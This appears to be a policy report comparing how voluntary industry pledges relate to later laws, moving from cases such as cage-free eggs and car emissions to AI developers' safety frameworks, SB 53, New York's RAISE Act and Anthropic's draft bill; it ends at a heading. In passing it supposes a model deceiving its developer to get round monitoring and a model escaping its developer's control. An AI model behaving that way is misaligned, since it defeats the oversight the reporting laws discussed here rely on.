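Firms that join a pledge late can still be useful to their industry, because in the American survey experiments, support for a strict rule fell most when every firm took part.

The three studies measured inspections, disclosure and emissions. They did not record whether legislators passed fewer laws where more firms volunteered, so the evidence on that question still comes mostly from individual cases.

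### The cases compared

The table rates the legal threat when firms made their pledges. The ratings are rough judgements, and a reader who knows a case well might rate it differently.

| Case | Legal threat | Share that joined | Cost disadvantage of firms that complied | Ease of checking | Did campaigners also want a law? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs, Michigan | Moderate | All the largest grocers | Large | Easy | Yes | Law in 2019 |
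| Pig crates, United States | Moderate | Over 60 food companies, few farms | Large | Easy | Yes | Some state laws, which the industry fought |
| Sullivan code, South Africa | Low at first | Some American employers | Small | Moderate | Yes | Law in 1986 |
| Certified timber, Europe | Low | Few tropical loggers | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | Narrower law in 2010 |
| Deforestation promises, Europe | Low | Many large brands | Moderate | Hard | Yes | Law in 2023, then two delays |
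| Soy moratorium, Brazil | Low | About 90% of Amazon soy | Small for traders | Easy | Yes, later | State laws against the pledge |
| Car emissions, Europe | High | Nearly all car makers | Moderate | Easy | Yes | Law delayed, then passed in 2009 |
| Climate declaration, Germany | High | 15 industry associations | Small | Hard | Yes | Tax after four years, with a low rate for industry |
| Responsible Care, United States | High on accidents, otherwise low | All association members | Small | Hard | Yes | Accident law in 1990, wider reform in 2016 |
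| Clothing factories, United States | Low | A few brands | Moderate | Hard | Some did | No general federal law |
| Cocoa protocol, United States | Moderate | The main chocolate makers | Small | Hard | Some legislators did | Label bill dropped |
| Online advertising code, United States | Moderate | The largest networks, then few | Small | Moderate | Yes | No general federal law |
| Food advertising, United States | Low | Ten large companies at first | Small | Moderate | Yes | No federal law |

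These cases suggest six conditions that affect whether a law follows a pledge. Each could be wrong, and each has at least one case that fits it badly.

1. The stronger the legal threat when firms make a pledge, the longer the pledge delays a law. The European car agreement fits this well. Responsible Care fits worst, because the threat of rules on chemical accidents was high and Congress passed them in 1990 anyway.
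2. A pledge by a whole industry delays a law more than a pledge by part of it. Cage-free eggs fit worst, because three state legislatures passed laws in 2019, after all the largest grocers had pledged. One possible reason is that the grocers were united but the egg producers, whom the laws would also bind, were not.
3. Firms that have paid to comply will support a law if their rivals can still undercut them. Michigan's egg producers did. Mondelez fits worst, since it had run a sustainable cocoa programme for over a decade and still asked the EU to delay its deforestation law.
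4. A law follows a failed pledge sooner if outsiders can easily measure the failure. Official tests showed that car makers were behind, and the European Commission announced binding limits before their deadline had even passed. Online privacy fits worst, because the Federal Trade Commission's survey exposed the failure and Congress still never passed a law.
5. A pledge is more likely to lead to a law if campaigners keep asking for one. The anti-apartheid movement did so throughout the life of the Sullivan code. Clothing fits worst, because unions and some members of Congress wanted binding rules on sweatshops and no general federal law followed.
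6. An agreement to hold off a law lasts only while the officials who made it are in power. A new German coalition introduced the energy tax within months of taking office. The car agreement fits worst, since it survived two changes of European Commission.

The third claim, about costs, has the best support from outside the table. Renckens's *Evaluating Public Interventions in Private Governance* (2020) compares four fields in which private groups certify goods as sustainable. The EU set its own rules for organic farming and biofuels but left the other two fields to private schemes. According to the University of Toronto's summary, such decisions depend on how much domestic producers would gain and how fragmented the private schemes are. American timber companies' support for the Lacey Act amendments fits the first explanation.

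Renckens also finds that the EU's rules set minimum standards but left private schemes much of their authority. A law that follows a pledge may therefore bind the least careful firms while others continue to promise more. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, still certifies forests to a higher standard than the EU's timber laws require.

Outside evidence also supports the claim about officials. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* compares deals between regulators and firms in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France. It finds that such deals work when regulators can credibly commit to them, which is harder where power is fragmented and many groups can influence policy. An American agency that promises not to regulate cannot stop Congress, a state or the next president from doing so. Firms therefore have less reason to make concessions in return for such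 a promise, although they may still make a pledge on their own in the hope of discouraging all of these bodies from regulating.

The claim about campaigners has the weakest support. Someone was asking for a law in every case in the table, so the cases can't show what happens when nobody does. To test the claim, researchers would have to find cases where campaigners won a pledge and then stopped campaigning on the issue.

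### Why the well-known cases may mislead

Most voluntary programmes are obscure. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite counts of more than 300 environmental agreements between firms and governments in the European Union and around 200 in the United States. People remember the few where something happened, such as a law, a scandal or a broken promise.

Studying only the pledges with clear outcomes can badly distort an estimate of how often laws follow pledges. Suppose that companies make 500 pledges. Ten lead to laws, five clearly prevent one, and nothing much happens after the other 485. If historians write only about the first 15, their readers will conclude that two in three pledges lead to a law, when the true figure is one in 50.

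Another problem with the claim about legal threat is that every clear case of substitution will involve a serious threat, since a pledge can displace only a law that was on its way. This would be true even if pledges made under threat were no more effective than others. Researchers can avoid the problem by rating the threat from documents written before the pledge, without knowing what happened next.

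It is also easy to find six claims that fit 13 cases reasonably well, especially when the claims are drawn from those cases. They would be more convincing if they correctly predicted the outcomes of other cases.

A fuller count can correct some of these errors. Töller's *The Rise and Fall of Voluntary Agreements in German Environmental Policy* studies such agreements across Germany and examines 13 cases in detail, the earliest from 1977. Töller finds that the agreements were typical of German policy only in the 1980s and 1990s, and that their use then ended suddenly. Scholars had long considered them typical and expected their use to keep growing. Someone who knew only the 1995 climate declaration could easily have taken it for the start of a trend.

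### A better test

Researchers could learn more by comparing many places on a single issue, some where companies pledged early and some where they pledged late or not at all, and checking which places later passed a law. The records should begin before the first pledge. Otherwise, where companies pledged because they saw a law coming, the pledges would appear to have led to the law.

Cage-free eggs are probably the best issue for such a test, because much of the data already exists. Mendez and Peacock have published figures on pledges, campaigns and cage laws for 44 countries. Other researchers could use them to test whether pledges help explain the laws.

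This test would first require dating each law by when legislators passed it, not when it took effect, and separating bans on battery cages from bans on all cages. The EU adopted its battery cage ban in 1999, six years before the first big American pledges, so those pledges cannot have caused it. Very few countries had banned all cages by 2018, which leaves little to compare.

The figures on pledges are better. They come from ChickenWatch, a website where animal groups record each company's pledge, its deadline and whether the pledge followed private talks or a public campaign. On average, the countries had fewer than one campaign for every five pledges. Researchers could use these records to check whether pledges made after public campaigns affect later laws differently from pledges made after private talks.

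American states would make a closer comparison than countries because they share a national government and a food market. National chains usually pledge for every state at once, which makes the comparison harder, but chains are more important in some states than in others. Meijer, for example, sells a lot of eggs in Michigan and none in California. A researcher could estimate the share of each state's grocery sales that went to companies that had pledged, year by year, and check whether legislatures acted sooner where that share was higher. Mendez and Peacock found that companies' shares of the egg market are rarely available, so the estimate would have to rely on total sales or numbers of shops.

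The researcher would also need to control for states' politics. Delmas and Montes-Sancho used the League of Conservation Voters' scores, which rate members of Congress on their environmental votes, and animal advocacy groups publish similar scores. States that allow ballot measures need separate treatment.

Fifty states may still be too few for a reliable comparison. Suppose that nine pass a law, seven of them among the 25 states with the most pledges and two among the other 25. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. Counting bills, committee votes and amendments as well as laws would give researchers more to compare, and would also show whether pledges change how strict the bills are.

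Campaigners could produce stronger evidence themselves. A group that wants pledges from 20 regional supermarket chains, but has the staff to campaign against only ten, could choose the ten at random. Apart from the campaigns, the states where those ten operate would then differ only by chance from the states where the other ten operate. The group would have to leave the other ten alone until it could see what legislators did, which could take several years.

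## How AI companies' voluntary commitments have fed into law

Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable ones) began publishing safety promises in 2023, when no law required them. California, New York and the European Union have since made some of those promises binding. Congress has not, although several of the companies now say they want a federal law.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

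A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to pause training if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

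In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made a broader set of promises at the White House. They would test models before release, share information about risks, guard unreleased models against theft and report publicly on what new models could do. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. Three months later President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, which made one of the promises mandatory. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

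Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft framework by the deadline and finished it six months late.

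Governments invited AI companies to make these promises while legislators were discussing laws, and no boycott forced the companies to agree. The promises therefore resemble the European car makers' agreement more than a cage-free pledge, and promises of that kind are more likely than cage-free pledges to displace a law.

### How the frameworks became law

California's legislature acted first, passing SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that Congress should set such rules. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out expensive models regardless of how people used them. But he also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so the veto is poor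 evidence that he was satisfied with voluntary promises.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted key elements of their report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, and the final version takes effect in January 2027.

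The EU took a different route with its AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's requirements either way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

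| Text | Safety framework | Incident reports | Whistleblowers | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | None, but companies report publicly on new models | Share information, with no deadline | Nothing | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publish one, and hold back a model whose risks stay intolerable | No specific duty | Nothing | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Publish and follow one, with yearly outside audits. No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | 72 hours | Protects employees and contractors | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |
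| EU code and AI Act | Send one to the regulator, and publish a summary if necessary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No retaliation against staff who report problems | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (2025) | Publish and follow one | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Protects employees who work on severe risks | $1 million for each violation |
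| RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | Publish and follow one | 72 hours | Nothing new | $1 million, then $3 million |

The duty to publish a framework comes directly from the companies' own practice. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one, in the words of the bill digest on CalMatters, a news site that tracks Californian legislation. According to the law's preamble, major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but the legislature acted because not all of them were reporting enough. This is as clear a record of codification as the match between Sullivan's code and the anti-apartheid Act.

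Legislators left the strongest of the voluntary promises out of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The Seoul signatories had said they would hold back a model if they could not make it safe enough. SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed both contained a legal version of this promise. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a company has to explain how it decides whether a model is safe to release, but it can choose its own safety standard.

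The deadlines for reporting incidents draw little from the pledges, since neither the White House nor the Seoul text set any. If a developer established on 1 March 2027 that a model had deceived it to get round the company's monitoring, it would have to report this to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. However, California defines an incident narrowly, counting the theft of a model only if someone dies or is injured as a result. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports it receives, according to a second version of Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

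Protection for whistleblowers came from outside the companies. In May 2024 former OpenAI employees revealed that the company had threatened to take back departing staff's shares if they criticised it, a practice OpenAI then dropped. The California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the sponsors of SB 53: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves severe risks, while SB 1047 would have covered contractors too. New York added no new protection and relies on its general labour law.

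So the companies' pledges supplied the model for one of the three duties. Legislators and campaigners supplied the other two, along with the penalties.

#### How large the penalties are

SB 53 applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a firm just above that threshold. It is 0.005% for a firm with $20 billion in revenue, which the EU could fine $600 million. SB 1047's penalties would have fallen between the two. A company that spent $200 million on the computing for a model could have faced a $20 million penalty for a first serious violation.

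California's attorney general enforces SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. The embarrassment of a state lawsuit would hurt a company far more than a $1 million fine. But Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and asks whether disclosure rules are enough for catastrophic risks.

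#### How California's law weakened New York's

The RAISE Act was stricter before Hochul signed it. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the governor's condition was that the Act be brought closer to California's. The original version covered developers that had spent $100 million on computing, whatever their revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended Act uses California's $500 million revenue threshold for its main duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it also cuts the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead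 of $30 million.

California's moderate law gave Hochul and the industry a standard to bargain down to, much as the Swiss parliament's mild law helped defeat a stricter one. But New York's law did not drop fully to that standard. It kept its 72-hour deadline and, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, gave a new state office the power to write further rules. That power could matter more than the penalties, because officials can tighten the requirements without new legislation.

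### Promises that companies loosened

A law that requires a company to follow its own framework is only as strict as that framework. Under SB 53, a company may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers had been rewriting their voluntary commitments before the law took effect. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, weeks before it published a safety report. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

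The most important change came in February 2026, after SB 53 was in force, when Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards in advance. The company argued that stopping alone would not help if its competitors carried on. SB 53 did not prevent the change, partly because a company can leave its strongest promises out of the document it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic had published a separate document for that purpose and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

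The binding documents can also be unclear, and the companies that write them have a reason to leave their obligations vague. In the same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

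When companies loosen their voluntary commitments, they can strengthen the case for a law, as European carmakers did by missing their targets. The loosening gives legislators evidence that competition can undo a voluntary limit, and Anthropic in effect said so when it explained why it loosened its own commitment.

### Promises offered instead of laws

OpenAI has twice proposed letting voluntary action substitute for state law. In March 2025 it suggested to the White House that developers who volunteered to work with the federal government get relief from state AI laws. That August it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not go that far. SB 53 lets the state accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of its own only if the federal standard is about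 as strict.

The federal government has been more receptive to self-regulation. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to Basu, the accord makes self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of AI safety failures.

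That day, the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

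This is good evidence that officials prefer promises to a law, but weaker evidence that the promises displaced one. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had already found no consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described industry warnings running into "political intransigence in Washington". If the accord displaced anything, it was most likely the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, thought these talks, which OpenAI supported more than any other company, could advance that week. The accord may have delayed a law if it made the talks seem less urgent, but they were already fragile.

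The accord could also lead to a law. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. The signatories disagreed with the administration about what they had signed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

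### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal safety rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. California's SB 53 followed that failure (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). When Governor Newsom signed it, he mentioned "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). In December, Trump renewed the effort with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act days later (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

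In 2026 supporters of overriding state AI laws began to offer federal rules in return. A draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have set such rules and suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of it as the FRONTIER Act, which is now the main frontier AI bill before Congress. It would require developers to undergo assessments by licensed outside evaluators and would override state laws on frontier AI safety.

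Egg producers sought the same exchange in 2011, when they offered to accept a national standard if it replaced the states' rules. The federal AI duties would be stronger than SB 53's in one respect, because they would require outside assessments and SB 53 does not. But a federal override would stop states from responding to the capabilities of the next generation of models, and states have passed all the binding American AI safety rules so far.

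### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft and told Politico that it contained policies the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The government could then seek to block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's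 control.

These figures resemble those in SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a company must plan for and disclose, even years ahead. In Anthropic's draft, they define the harm the government must prove is about to happen before it can act. A model that might help somebody cause a pandemic within a few years could therefore be covered by SB 53 without giving the government grounds to act under Anthropic's draft.

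Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out four main objections:

- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the think tank LawAI, predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Forest certifiers face the same temptation.
- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model in use.
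- The override would cover SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not do.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another Act of Congress.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, argued that the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law, and said it made him "viscerally angry".

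Hashim grants that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including its rules on company security and on AI that carries out AI research. The court hearing can also be defended. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and a developer in that position has reason to fear that officials would use a power to block models against companies they dislike. That fear explains the demand for a judge better than it explains the lack of licensing for evaluators, which protects a developer from scrutiny of any kind.

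The reaction put Anthropic "on the defensive", according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

#### Amodei's November proposals

Anthropic's public position then changed. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a broader power to pace development. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei also listed steps that Anthropic had begun to take voluntarily, and hoped to formalise them.

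Amodei's essay takes a very different position on state laws from the October draft. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He adds that complying with such a law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. Critics had pressed Anthropic on exactly these points, so their complaints probably had some effect. But an essay commits a company to less than a clause in a bill does, so Anthropic's revised draft will be better evidence of what it wants.

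### Level playing field or regulatory capture

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that first called for a slowdown, Amodei acknowledges having heard it before.

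This name is used for two opposite complaints. Sacks says incumbents want heavy rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. The safety groups say of the October draft that an incumbent wants light rules now to prevent heavier ones later. Both complaints could be true of different clauses, but the evidence for each is different.

Sacks's version is weak when applied to the state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which spares nearly every start-up. The duties also cost a large firm little. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 partly because it would create a level playing field, since companies that disclosed their risks would otherwise feel pressure to disclose less. Michigan egg producers made the same argument, but much less money is at stake here because a developer that already publishes a framework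 loses little if a rival does not.

Pacing commitments are different because a company that slows down alone could lose a great deal. If a developer built two much stronger models a year, waited 60 to 90 days after each, and stopped its other work during those waits, it would lose four to six months of progress every year while its rivals kept working. A firm that sincerely wants to slow down would therefore need a law to make its competitors slow down too. Anthropic's reason for abandoning its 2023 promise fits this explanation.

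It also fits a less admirable kind of self-interest. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A rule that slowed every developer equally would preserve the leader's advantage. But if the proposed wait applied only to the company with the strongest model, the others could catch up in the meantime. Whether pacing would entrench Anthropic depends on details that the essay leaves open.

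The safety groups' version of the charge has better support because it rests on the text of a bill, which would have stopped regulators from raising the standard later and states from adding to it. A company that wanted only to bind its rivals would need neither provision, but both make sense for a company that wants the law to stay close to what it already does. A weak statute would serve that company in the same way as a minimal pledge, but it is harder to replace. Legislators can still act the year after a pledge, whereas the October draft would have blocked the states from acting and left only Congress, which took 40 years to overhaul its main chemicals law.

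Anthropic seems to have both motives. It supported SB 53, which required very little that it was not already doing. It then asked Congress for weaker terms than those in a bill already before Congress, and a few weeks later asked for some that would burden it considerably. Legislators can accept a company's support for a law without deciding which request was sincere, and take the terms from others, as California did when it worked from its own experts' report and the advocacy groups' bill.

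### The Manchester Compact

In Britain, the Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and a minister said that year that the government would put developers' voluntary testing agreements on a legal footing. No such bill has followed, and ministers now want international principles before a law.

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" among governments, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that the international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international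 agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The compact would be a promise by governments rather than companies, so it is not self-regulation, but it could delay a British law in much the same way by giving ministers something to wait for. They have a reasonable case for waiting because most leading developers are American, and a common standard would bind more of them than a British one would. But the EU did not wait for an agreement before setting rules for every developer that sells there, and Britain could do the same.

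## Which pattern pressure on AI developers is likely to follow

Governments asked for most of the AI safety promises that later became law. Campaigners have also pressured developers directly, but their record is short and their victories seem small compared with the cage-free pledges.

### What campaigners have won

The Midas Project borrowed most directly from the egg campaigns. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, came from animal advocacy. One of its early campaigns targeted Cognition, which makes AI coding agents. Johnston reasoned that campaigns against larger targets need more resources, so the group should build up its supporters before taking on the biggest developers. Cognition was well behind on safety and "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this".

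The group also checks whether companies keep their promises. In February 2025 it published a tracker of the Seoul commitments and concluded that companies had fallen short, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. Since SB 53 took effect, the group has used the same method to check compliance with the law. In its SB 53 framework, OpenAI promises to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI released three models between June and September without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

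PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, took up Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had promised in Seoul to explain what part governments played in its testing, but it would not tell reporters whether any government had tested this model, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI planned a protest of about 100 people for June 2025 and then published the letter that 60 British lawmakers signed. The letter demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers for each release.

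Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that a Google DeepMind spokesperson said in reply that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. PauseAI therefore won part of one demand, but the press statement did not commit Google to anything at its next release. Google also published a longer safety report in late June, but it had promised one in May, before the protest.

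#### The ChatGPT boycott

QuitGPT, a consumer boycott of ChatGPT, grew quickly after OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to supply AI to the Pentagon. Hours earlier, the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing a contract that lacked explicit limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. By 3 March OpenAI was renegotiating its deal, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

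The new terms forbid the intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance, and intelligence agencies would need a separate change to the contract to use the systems. Protesters had demanded a public, legally binding refusal to work on either mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’*. The new surveillance terms did not cover weapons, and legal experts doubted that the terms were enforceable.

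It is hard to say how much of this the boycott achieved. Many of OpenAI's employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and some researchers criticised the deal in public. OpenAI gave way within four days, before cancellations could have reduced its revenue much. Embarrassment and the fear of losing staff probably mattered at least as much as lost customers.

The boycott's figures are also imprecise. Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026) reports the organisers' claim of 1.5 million participants, a count that includes people who only shared a message. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* reports that American uninstalls of the app rose by 295% on 28 February, but deleting an app does not cancel a subscription. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel by June.

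If all 700,000 had been paying $20 a month and kept their word, OpenAI would lose $168 million a year. That threat is easily enough to change the wording of a contract, but far too small to win a training halt of several months, which would probably cost a leading developer billions.

#### Children and chatbots

Pressure over children's safety has produced company concessions and a state law, but work on the law began first. California legislators introduced a bill on companion chatbots in January 2025. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company launched parental controls at the end of September, after the legislature had passed the bill. Governor Newsom signed it in October as SB 243. Operators must now have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind children every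 three hours that they are talking to a machine.

The parental controls therefore cannot have caused SB 243. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day he signed SB 243. His stated objection, that the stricter bill could amount to a complete ban on children's use of such chatbots, would apply with or without parental controls, though the controls might also have made the bill seem less necessary.

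#### The employees' letter

The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", pressed the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites a breakdown by company, using headcounts from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's.

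Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, which did not commit the companies to anything. A letter signed by a chief executive is closer to lobbying by the industry than to a campaign against it.

#### Who asked for what

The table separates the concessions that outsiders won from the commitments that governments requested.

| Who applied the pressure | What companies agreed to | What makes it binding |
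|---|---|---|
| Customers, protesters and OpenAI staff (2026) | OpenAI narrows its Pentagon contract | The contract itself, which the public cannot enforce |
| PauseAI and British lawmakers (2025) | Google names one outside tester | Nothing |
| Parents who sued (2025) | OpenAI adds parental controls | Nothing, though SB 243 covers related ground |
| The US, British and Korean governments (2023–24) | Testing, public reports and safety frameworks | State laws and the EU's AI Act, in part |
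| The White House (September 2026) | Internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight | Nothing yet |

No campaign victory over an AI developer has clearly led to a law. The safety frameworks that legislators copied came from developers themselves and from summits such as the one in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the British and Korean governments announced the companies' commitments there. The way these frameworks became law is therefore weak evidence about whether campaigners' future victories will lead to regulation or replace it.

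### How the conditions apply to AI

#### A few firms can speak for the industry

The egg campaigners needed hundreds of signatures to cover most of the market, while the September accord needed six. In the American survey experiments, support for a strict rule fell sharply only when every firm joined a programme. A handful of AI developers can therefore easily make the kind of pledge most likely to weaken demand for a law.

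Two things reduce this danger. Respondents in those experiments had no reason to doubt the programmes, whereas people have watched AI developers rewrite their promises. The accord also leaves out every foreign developer, including the Chinese companies that release models anyone can download, so voters who worry about those models may not think the problem is solved.

Campaigners are also still asking for binding rules. In October 2026, two weeks after the accord, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) introduced Team Human, a new public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down.

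#### The legal threat has grown

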